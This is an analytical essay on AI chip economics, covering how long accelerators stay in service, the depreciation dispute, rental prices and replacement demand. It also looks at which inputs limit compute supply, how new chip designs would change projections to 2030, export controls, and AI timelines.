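A new accelerator design affects chip sales first. The chips already in data centres keep working, and their owners must decide how long to keep running them. A chip's "life" can mean three different periods. Physical life is how long the chip works, accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads its cost, and service life is how long it is worth running. Forecasts of chip sales depend mainly on service life, which is also the hardest of the three to predict.

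### How often chips fail

Installed chips rarely stop being useful because they physically fail. The best-known evidence to the contrary comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faulty GPUs caused 148 unplanned interruptions and faulty HBM caused another 72, or about nine a year per hundred chips. People often quote this as a 9% failure rate, but Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Meta counted interruptions, and that a restart fixes most memory errors, so the chip doesn't need replacing.

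Replacements are much rarer. Operators of Delta, an American academic supercomputer, replaced six GPUs. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for its A100s (the generation before the H100) and 0.82% for its H100s. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements in 146 days, so the true rate could be as high as 3%. Even at that rate, 83% of the chips would still work after six years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran over 27,000 of Nvidia's V100s for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error, a serious error that the chip can't correct.

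Cloud companies therefore retire chips that still work. Microsoft withdrew the V100 eight years after its launch, and Google withdrew the P100 after nine. Those figures overstate the typical service life, because a V100 that Microsoft bought two years after launch would have served for only six years.

### When to retire a chip

An owner with spare power should run a chip for as long as its revenue exceeds the cost of power and upkeep. The purchase price is irrelevant because it has already been spent.

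By Zeoli's figures, an A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.41 an hour to run. Of that, $0.05 is for electricity and $0.36 is for colocation (space and services in a data centre). The A100 is rated at 400 watts, and a whole facility draws about twice as much power as its chips, so $0.05 an hour works out to roughly 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even at the lowest rent, electricity could become 13 times as expensive before the owner would save money by switching the chip off.

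The A100's rent has fallen by about 18% a year since 2020, when Amazon charged $4.10. At that rate, a rent of $1.30 would take nearly six more years to fall to $0.41. The oldest A100s would then be almost 12 years old.

Where power is scarce, an old chip also takes up electricity that a new one could use. The owner should replace it when

(new rent − running cost − capital cost) ÷ new watts > (old rent − running cost) ÷ old watts

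The table uses rents for 28 November 2026 from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), except for the A100, where it uses the midpoint of Zeoli's range. It assumes that customers rent every chip around the clock and that running costs rise in proportion to power. The B200 costs $51,000, which is Epoch AI's figure of $37,000 plus 38% for the server, and its rent must recover this over five years with a 10% annual return.

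| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $1.30 | $2.95 | $9.52 |
| Rated power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Rent per kilowatt | $3.25 | $4.21 | $9.52 |
| Running cost per kilowatt | $1.03 | $1.03 | $1.03 |
| Capital cost per kilowatt | Already spent | Already spent | $1.54 |
| Left over per kilowatt | $2.22 | $3.18 | $6.95 |

At these rents, an owner with no spare power should replace both older chips. SemiAnalysis gives a lower B200 rent of $6.62, but that would still leave $4.05.

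Rents may not stay this high for five years. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) finds that contracts of three to six months pay about $40 million a year per megawatt, while five-year contracts pay a quarter to just under half of that. If H100 and B200 rents fell by the same percentage, replacement would be profitable as long as rents averaged at least 29% of today's level. Two of the three five-year prices that Cape Fear Advisors calculates are above 29%.

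Owners still run H100s and A100s in large numbers, partly because many can't get enough new chips to fill their new buildings, let alone replace the chips in their old ones. Rajgopal (2026) notes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that new chips may also need different power and cooling. Some owners have promised their old chips to customers. For example, CoreWeave signed an A100 contract in August 2026 that runs to 2029.

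### The dispute over depreciation

Depreciation is the part of an asset's cost that a company counts as an expense each year. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of $1 billion of servers, for which the annual expense is $167 million if they are depreciated over six years and $333 million if over three. The total expense is the same, but the longer period raises profits in the early years.

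The table shows the periods in the companies' latest annual reports. They apply to servers in general, since none of the companies lists GPUs separately. The Alphabet change comes from *The Useful Life Question* and the rest from Sean.

| Company | Accounting life | Change | Effect that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, some 5 | 5 to 6 in 2024; some back to 5 in 2025 | 2025: $1.4 billion more depreciation |
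| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most to 5.5 in 2025 | 2025: $2.9 billion less |
| Alphabet | Usually 6 years | 4 to 6 in 2023 | 2023: $3.9 billion less |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None in latest report | |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | 5 to 6 in 2023 | 2023: $20 million less in total expenses |

In their latest changes, both effective 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened its depreciation period and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It had also retired some equipment early, which added $920 million of depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, according to Calcbench's *On Amazon and Server Lifespans* (2025). That two companies with such similar needs disagree suggests the right period is hard to measure.

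Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in late 2025 that depreciation periods for AI chips were too long. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". According to *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026), he reasoned that because Nvidia releases new chips every 12 to 18 months, each generation loses its economic value long before it stops working. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument from the investment manager Chris Brightman, who contrasts AI hardware with steel mills and railways, whose owners depreciated them over 40 to 45 years.

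If Burry is right about chip lives, his figure now looks low. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If half of that buys servers that last three years but that the companies depreciate over six, they would understate depreciation on that one year's purchases by about $61 billion a year, or over $180 billion in three years. They would then have to write off that amount.

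Nvidia replies that customers are still using the old chips. Colette Kress said in August 2026 that Nvidia's hardware was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal, an accounting scholar, thinks this doesn't settle the matter, because a chip can be economically obsolete while it is still running. A chip still in use may already earn too little to justify its value in the accounts.

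Zeoli defends the six-year lifespan but objects to spreading the cost evenly over it. In his example, an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and would earn about $12,000 in its sixth. Straight-line depreciation is $6,667 every year, which is 21% of the first year's earnings and 56% of the sixth's. A company that keeps buying more chips has mostly new ones, so its profits look good until growth slows. Zeoli calculates that depreciation would take 31% of the earnings of a fleet growing 50% a year, and 40% if the fleet stopped growing.

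This criticism seems stronger than Burry's, since it holds even if chips last six years. But Zeoli's H100 started out when rents were unusually high, above $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. At $2.35 an hour, the contract rent he assumes for later years, the same chip would need more than three years to earn back its $40,000. So whether a chip lasts three years or six matters a lot to anyone who bought when rents were lower.

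### What older chips earned in 2026

Rents for older chips mostly rose in 2026, which one would not expect from Burry's argument. One-year contracts for an H100 fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. Short-term rents were higher, at $2.75 in September and $2.95 in late November.

Estimates of H100 rental prices depend on whether they use actual or advertised prices. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A forecaster who compared an early series of actual prices with a later series of advertised prices could mistake this difference for a 29% increase.

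Resale prices would measure an old chip's value more directly, but few of these chips are resold. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026) reports that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two other neoclouds bar them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Rajgopal adds that shortages and gluts distort the few prices that exist.

Google's old TPUs are another common piece of evidence. At an event in October 2025, Amin Vahdat, who oversees Google's AI infrastructure, said that "our 7- and 8-year-old TPUs have 100 percent utilization", according to the transcript in a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint*. He added that everyone would prefer the latest generation but would "take whatever they can get", and that power, land, permits and parts were limiting supply. His statement is good evidence that accelerators can run for eight years, but weak evidence of what they would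 earn if newer ones were plentiful. It also leaves out how many TPUs of that age Google had already removed.

In late November, supply briefly seemed to be catching up with demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. American restrictions on Chinese customers had also freed some capacity. But firms that track rents told TechCrunch they had seen only a small, one-time dip (Сизов, 2026, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report). By their figures, B200 rents were still 20% to 40% higher than three months earlier.

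The falling price of tokens is a more serious worry for owners. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell sharply in 2026 while chip rents rose. An old chip produces more tokens per hour only if its software improves, so its revenue must eventually follow the token price. Cloud customers can use investors' money to pay rising rents for a while, but probably not for six years.

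### What a new design would do to older chips

A shortage can hide obsolescence because customers who can't get new chips bid up the rental price of old ones. Once new chips are plentiful, nobody will pay more for an old chip than it would cost to do the same work on a new one.

The earlier figures give a rough idea of the difference. With ample supply, competition would push the B200's rent down towards its full cost of $2.57 an hour ($1.03 for running costs and $1.54 for capital). A B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so an hour of H100 time would be worth about $1.10. The H100 costs $0.72 an hour to run by the table's method, so its hourly earnings after running costs would fall by more than 80%, from $2.23 to about $0.40. The owner would still keep it running if power were available, so it could remain fully used despite the fall in earnings.

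The A100 would be borderline. It has about a seventh of the B200's 8-bit speed, which would make it worth $0.36 an hour, just below its running cost. But it has a quarter of the B200's memory bandwidth, so it would be worth about $0.64 an hour for work limited by memory.

A better design would further reduce the maximum rent that owners of older chips could charge. If a new chip did three times the work of a B200 for the same cost and power, an hour of H100 time would be worth less than $0.40, and the owner would do better to switch the chip off even with spare power available. The same thing happened in 2013 to the GPUs that miners used for bitcoin.

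AI hardware would probably lose value less suddenly. Factories would need time to make enough of the new chips, and older GPUs would still be used for any work that the new design did badly. If the new design were an SRAM chip, that work would include cheap overnight jobs.

### Replacement demand

Service life matters to vendors because owners replace the chips they retire. If the number of chips in service is constant, then

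yearly replacement sales = installed base ÷ service life

An installed base of 30 million chips would need 10 million replacements a year if chips last three years, and 5 million if they last six. An error in service life alone can therefore make a forecast for a mature market wrong by a factor of two.

When sales grow fast, replacements are a much smaller share of them, because the chips being retired date from years when vendors sold far fewer. If sales grow at a yearly rate g and every chip lasts L years, replacements make up 1 ÷ (1 + g)^L of sales.

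| Yearly growth in sales | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 75% | 56% |
| 50% | 30% | 9% |
| 150% | 6% | 0.4% |

The growth rate in the last row is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the recent growth in computing power sold. Unit sales grow more slowly, so the 50% row is a better guide to the number of chips.

Service life would matter much more if growth stopped. Suppose sales have grown by 50% a year for a long time, and owners then buy only enough chips to replace the ones they retire. With a three-year life, sales would fall by 56% in the first year and return to their old level in the third. With a six-year life, they would fall by 87% and take six years to recover. Short lives would therefore hurt the cloud companies that own the chips but make a slump milder for Nvidia.

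Owners choose how long to keep their chips, but these calculations treat service life as fixed. A cloud company short of money can run its old chips for another year or two, so vendors may lose replacement sales when they need them most. Owners also don't have to replace chips one for one. An owner who wants only the same amount of computing could replace 23 H100s with 10 B200s.

A new design could bring many retirements forward at once. If sales grow 50% a year and chips last six years, the chips in service equal about 2.7 times the latest year's sales. If a new chip did three times the work of the average old one, replacing all the chips in service would take about 11 months of production at the latest year's rate. The makers of the new design would get those sales, so a forecaster who had credited all replacement demand to the current suppliers would overestimate those suppliers' revenue.

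## What projections of compute supply assume about hardware

A new accelerator design changes how much computing power manufacturers can make, because it needs different amounts of silicon, memory and electricity. Most projections of compute supply use a single growth rate that doesn't show those amounts separately.

### The supply formula

An accelerator needs four main inputs before it can do any work: logic wafers for its processor dies, advanced packaging, HBM, and power at the data centre. Whichever input runs out first sets the number of chips:

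yearly capacity = performance per chip × the smallest of (supply of each input ÷ amount needed per chip)

The table applies this to a year in which every buyer wants Nvidia's B300. The supplies of logic, packaging and HBM come from Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. The example also makes several round assumptions: AI companies can get a quarter of the world's 3.8 million advanced logic wafers, HBM costs $15 a gigabyte, new sites supply 25 gigawatts, a logic wafer yields about 20 working B300s, and a packaging wafer yields about 15.

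| Input | Yearly supply | Needed per B300 | B300s it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 950,000 wafers | 1/20 wafer | 19.0 million |
| Packaging | 640,000 wafers | 1/15 wafer | 9.6 million |
| HBM | 2.33 billion GB | 288 GB | 8.1 million |
| Power, whole facility | 25 GW | 2.8 kW | 8.9 million |

HBM runs out first, limiting production to 8.1 million B300s. Each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, so capacity is about 20 million H100-equivalents. Actual sales in 2025 were nearer 13 million H100-equivalents, partly because buyers were still taking older chips such as the H200, which uses 141 gigabytes of HBM per H100-equivalent, compared with 115 for a B300.

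In this example, doubling the supply of logic wafers would add no compute. Doubling the supply of HBM would add only 10%, because available power would then become the limit.

### Who uses the packaging, memory and logic

According to a widely repeated finding from Epoch AI, four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025 but about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A later version of the same work gives about 90% for HBM, 87% for packaging and 10% for logic.

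The totals are estimates, because TSMC and the memory makers don't publish them. For logic, Epoch AI starts from TSMC's revenue. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which at about $20,000 each is 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes TSMC has 90% of the market, which makes the world total about 445,000. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's output that quarter at 385,000, fairly close to Epoch AI's 400,000. Epoch AI then multiplies each designer's chip sales by the parts in each chip, and adds chips finished but unsold.

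With the 2025 mix of chips, using all the available HBM would have raised accelerator output by about 11%, and using all the available packaging would have raised it by 15%. The logic supply would have allowed ten times as many accelerators, but only by taking wafers from every phone and computer maker. Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI designers combined.

The scarcest input has already changed once, from packaging to memory. The four designers took 99% of packaging in the first quarter of 2025 and 84% by the fourth, after TSMC expanded. Over the same year, their share of HBM rose to 97%. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

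### How large the installed base is

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the H100-equivalents sold each quarter. If quarterly sales grow at a steady rate, the cumulative total eventually grows at that rate too.

The rate since 2024 is lower, at 2.5-fold a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). The 3.3-fold figure includes a surge in 2023, when sales grew about sixfold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That surge followed the release of ChatGPT and is unlikely to recur. Growth may have slowed further during the period since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any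 sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026, so the slowdown may only reflect the gap between chip generations.

Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of them were running if chips take three months to install, and 12 million if they take six. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

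If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold would have reached about 33 million by mid-2026 and would be around 50 million by the end of the year. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies a higher total of 44 million in July, because it reports that the largest sites have the capacity of 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed computing. But the list includes sites still under construction, so the 12 million probably counts some chips not yet installed.

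### Projections that can already be checked

In an August 2024 study of whether AI developers could keep scaling up their training runs until 2030, Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then. Power was the tightest limit. Chip supply alone would have allowed 9 × 10²⁹ operations, with about 100 million H100-equivalents (range: 20 million to 400 million) working on one run.

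The study explicitly assumed that accelerators would keep needing HBM and advanced packaging, and that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Packaging capacity has since grown faster, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, or about 120% a year.

Training runs have grown more slowly than the study's starting trend of fourfold growth a year. Fourfold growth from GPT-4 in March 2023 would have led to a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026. The largest estimate so far, according to Our World in Data, is about a third of that, at 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month. However, about half of notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run may already have happened. Developers could still reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030 if their largest runs grew 3.5-fold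 a year until then. The study was about what would be possible, so a shortfall wouldn't prove it wrong.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts with the support of about 30 governments, made a bolder projection. If trends continued, some models would use about 100 times as much training compute by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the largest 2023 models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations respectively. Astra's training compute is 45 times GPT-4's and 19 times Gemini Ultra's. With less than a month left in 2026, the projection for the end of the year looks too high by a factor of two to five.

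The 2026 edition is more cautious. It says progress could plausibly slow before 2030, for example because of a shortage of data or energy, but could also continue at its current rate or accelerate sharply. This range is so broad that it hardly depends on which chips people use, but it is little help to anyone who needs a numerical forecast.

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, has been fairly accurate so far. It projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to about 100 million in December 2027. This growth would come from a 1.65-fold annual increase in chip production and a 1.35-fold annual increase in performance per chip. At a constant rate, the forecast implies about 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's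 estimate of 20 million sold. Its starting figure was probably a little high and its growth rate too low, so the two errors partly cancelled. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year for another two years, it will reach 125 million by the end of 2027, so the forecast may turn out slightly low.

### Projections to 2030 and beyond

The next table extends four recent trends or forecasts to the end of 2030. All four assume accelerators broadly like today's, and the highest result is almost 20 times the lowest.

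| Basis of the projection | H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022 | 7.8 billion |
| Capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales have since 2024 | 2.0 billion |
| The same until the end of 2027, then SemiAnalysis's spending forecast | 0.8 billion |
| The same until the end of 2026, then a doubling of power | 0.4 billion |

Electricity supply probably rules out the largest figure, 7.8 billion H100-equivalents. If every chip were as efficient as a TPUv7, which draws about 417 watts per H100-equivalent, that much compute would need 3,300 gigawatts. The whole world generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average.

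SemiAnalysis forecast in November that spending on accelerators would rise from $627 billion in 2027 to $923 billion in 2030, or 14% a year. If computing per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the capacity added each year would grow only 1.7-fold annually after 2027.

The power-based figure starts from a report by the International Energy Agency. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. If power doubled over the four years from the end of 2026 while computing grew 2.5-fold every year, computing per watt would have to rise about 20-fold over that period.

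Records at the largest sites suggest a much slower improvement in computing per watt. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Computing per watt at these sites has therefore grown about 1.43-fold a year, or a little over fourfold in four years. With a doubling of power, that rate would increase capacity about eightfold by 2030.

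The agency may be too cautious about power, as forecasters have been about most things in this boom. But a projection of 2 billion H100-equivalents assumes either much more electricity than the agency expects or a very large jump in efficiency. Few forecasters who start from past sales mention this.

Spending is another constraint. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Once the leading AI companies use most of the world's supply, sustaining fourfold growth in their computing would require spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

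Some projections are based on specific chips. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) projects the energy use of AI video services by assuming that operators have only H100s in 2026 and 95% B200s by 2030. Both assumptions already look dated, since the H100 had dropped below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

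Coignion and colleagues project that electricity use will rise 74-fold by 2030, to about 54 trillion watt-hours a year, mostly because videos will become longer and sharper as well as more numerous. Better chips probably wouldn't change their main conclusion. Electricity use would still rise roughly 15-fold if chips were five times as efficient as they assume.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates how many AI systems will exist, as far ahead as 2050, with traits such as agency and personality that might entitle them to moral consideration. One of his two methods extends trends in the output and efficiency of AI chips. He doubts that computing power will be a hard limit, because chipmakers have met demand for the past half-century.

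That assumption doesn't depend on any particular chip lasting, and Nordhaus's long record of falling computing costs supports it. The assumption is weaker over periods of only a few years. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Shiller himself thinks current trends are reasonably safe until 2030 and increasingly uncertain after that.

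### Four changes of design

The table below shows the earlier example with different chips but the same supply of inputs. The cases are deliberately extreme because they assume a complete change within a year, which is faster than any real change would be.

| Hardware | Scarcest input | Capacity, million H100-equivalents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300s only | HBM | 20.2 | |
| Google's TPUv7 only | Packaging | 22.1 | +9% |
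| B300s plus chips without HBM | Power | 21.7 | +7% |
| Chips without HBM only | Power | 15.5 | −23% |
| B300s plus hardwired chips for a tenth of the work | HBM | 22.5 | +11% |

**Custom chips replace GPUs.** A TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s, carries 192 gigabytes of HBM and has a rated power of 960 watts. The example assumes it uses as much silicon and packaging as a B300. Packaging would limit production to 9.6 million TPUs, although there would be enough HBM for 12.1 million.

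Capacity would hardly change, but spending on chips would fall from about $348 billion to $112 billion at the prices Epoch AI uses. This change would therefore invalidate a projection of chip revenue but not one of compute supply.

The estimated capacity depends on which manufacturing process the chips use. The TPUv7 uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, while the B300 uses an older one. Making 9.6 million TPUs would take 34% of the world's 3-nanometre wafers in 2025. If accelerator makers could get only a quarter of those wafers, capacity would be about 16 million H100-equivalents, a fifth less than with B300s. Nvidia's Rubin also moves to 3 nanometres, which is one reason Epoch AI expects logic capacity to become scarcer.

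Custom chips would help more if power were the only limit. The same 25 gigawatts could power 34% more computing capacity in TPUs than in B300s. OpenAI reports a larger advantage for Jalapeño, an inference chip it designed with Broadcom. In the company's own tests on selected inference work, the chip's throughput per kilowatt was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 (Hart, 2026, *OpenAI Jalapeño Chip Beats Nvidia on Inference Efficiency*).

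**Inference moves to chips without HBM.** Nvidia's Groq 3, which keeps parameters in on-chip memory, counts as 0.62 of an H100. The example assumes that a wafer yields 40 of these chips, that they need no advanced packaging, and that each draws 500 watts, or a kilowatt including its share of the facility's other power use. They need twice as much silicon per H100-equivalent as B300s. Replacing all 20 million H100-equivalents with Groq 3s would take about 410,000 extra wafers, or 11% of the world's advanced supply.

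Holding a large model takes far more silicon with Groq chips than with GPUs. Amazon's Ergo fits in the HBM of four B300s, which take up a fifth of a wafer, but it would fill about 2,200 Groq chips, or 55 wafers. Each copy therefore needs roughly 275 times as much silicon, which an operator can justify only by sending that copy a lot of traffic. Groq chips also have half the peak arithmetic per wafer, so they produce more tokens from the same silicon only if they keep their arithmetic units more than twice as busy as GPUs do. This seems achievable for long conversations, in which an H100 uses less than a fifth of its peak.

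The four chip designers could afford the extra silicon. They spent about $47 billion on HBM, packaging and logic in 2025, and only $7 billion of that went to logic. The full $47 billion would have bought almost seven times as many logic wafers, if TSMC had been able to make them.

Power limits the number of Groq chips more than wafer supply does. If buyers kept all their B300s and added Groq chips, the 25 gigawatts of available power would run out after 2.3 million Groq chips. With unlimited power, the remaining wafers would be enough for 22 million, which would raise capacity by 67%.

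The 500 watts is the least reliable number in this estimate. If each chip drew 300 watts, a complete switch would raise capacity by 17% instead of lowering it by 23%. We therefore can't be sure whether the switch would raise or lower capacity, but it is fairly clear that avoiding HBM wouldn't multiply the world's computing power while electricity is also scarce.

Taalas builds models directly into a chip's circuits. On a small model, its first chip does roughly 0.7 times the work of an H100 running at 20% of its peak, without HBM and using about a seventh of the H100's energy per token.

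Handling a tenth of all AI work would take 3.3 million hardwired chips, or about 2% of advanced logic wafers. All the B300s could then do other work, so total useful output would rise by 11%. If hardwired chips could handle 30% of the work, output would rise by 43%.

If a GPU lasts six years, a company that replaces its model every 18 months would need four sets of hardwired chips in that time. Hardwired chips would clearly increase the supply of compute, but the size of the increase depends on how much work a small, unchanging model can do.

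**A non-silicon device arrives late.** Suppose makers of ordinary accelerators sell 40 million a year in the early 2030s and each chip lasts five years, so 200 million are in service. In 2033 a company starts selling a photonic chip that does ten times as much work as an ordinary one. It sells 100,000 in the first year and triples its output each year, which would be very fast for a new kind of factory. By the end of 2035 it has sold 1.3 million chips, which add 6.5% to the world's capacity.

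If sales started in 2030 and tripled every year, the new chips would add 182%. That early start would invalidate every projection to 2035, though almost all of them would still hold with the later start. The best available dates for optical chips suggest that even 2033 is optimistic.

A chip that multiplied with light but still read model parameters from HBM would compete with GPUs for the same scarce memory, so it would add less to the compute supply than its peak speed suggests.

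### H100-equivalents and chip-based rules

The H100-equivalent remains a fair measure for custom chips such as TPUs, because they divide their work between arithmetic and memory much as GPUs do. But it greatly undercounts hardwired chips. Measured by arithmetic capacity, the 3.3 million Taalas chips in the example would count as only 2% of the B300s, but they do about 11% as much useful work because they use that capacity nearly all the time and GPUs do not.

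Even among HBM chips, 8-bit computing capacity is already becoming a poorer measure of useful output. Li's index of capacity for running AI agents grew 1.8 times as much in a year as 8-bit capacity did. If the ratio between the two kept growing by that factor every year, it would increase about tenfold in four years.

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* uses counts of training operations that aren't adjusted for number format, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. A developer that switched to narrower numbers could appear to have done a training run several times larger on the same chips. The counting method also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

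American export rules issued in October 2023 restrict chips by a score, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. The main threshold is 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800. A Groq 3, which has no HBM, scores about 9,800, so the rule would still cover it. A Taalas chip, which has one model hardwired into it, would score only about 2,200 if regulators counted its arithmetic as 8-bit, even though it can produce most of a busy H100's output on that model. This gap in the rule is minor as long as hardwired chips are useful only for small models, and they can't train new models.

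Export controls on memory are more vulnerable to a change in chip design. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM to China. According to Epoch AI, buyers other than the four American designers took about 36% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024, as Chinese companies stockpiled it, and about 15% in the next quarter. The rule had this effect because nearly every leading accelerator needs HBM. Good chips that didn't use HBM would weaken the control, although China would still need a large supply of advanced logic wafers, which the United States also restricts.

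### What this means for AI timelines

Many forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability use computing power as an input. If a new design multiplies supply by a fixed ratio, it moves the date at which the world reaches a given amount of computing by

shift in years = ln(new supply ÷ old supply) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

The table applies this to three results from the cases, at the recent growth rate and at the slower rate that the power projection implies.

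| Change in supply | Growth of 2.5-fold a year | Growth of 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| −23% (only chips without HBM) | 3 months later | 6 months later |
| +9% (only custom chips) | 1 month earlier | 2 months earlier |
| +67% (chips without HBM added, unlimited power) | 7 months earlier | 12 months earlier |

The growth rate of computing power matters much more than whether GPUs survive. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the world would have 2 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. At 1.7-fold annual growth from the end of 2026, reaching that total would take until late 2033. Someone who bases a timeline on computing power should therefore worry more about electricity and money than about GPUs being replaced.

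Frontier AI companies' computing can also grow faster than world supply for a time, if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies that start with 20% and quadruple their computing every year, while world supply triples, would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Until then they can outbid other users, so a modest shortfall in world supply would mostly hurt everyone else. After that, their computing could grow no faster than the world's.

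Chips without HBM and hardwired chips suit inference, so they would add to training capacity only by taking over inference work and freeing HBM chips for training. A timeline that depends on the largest possible training run would therefore change less than the table suggests.

A timeline that depends on AI systems doing research could change more. The AI 2027 forecast assumes that a leading company will use specialised inference chips to run its AI researchers at many times human thinking speed. A faster agent can try many more ideas in sequence, even if the world's total token output stays the same. H100-equivalents don't measure that speed, so a forecast that used them as its only hardware input would miss what may be the most important effect of the new designs.
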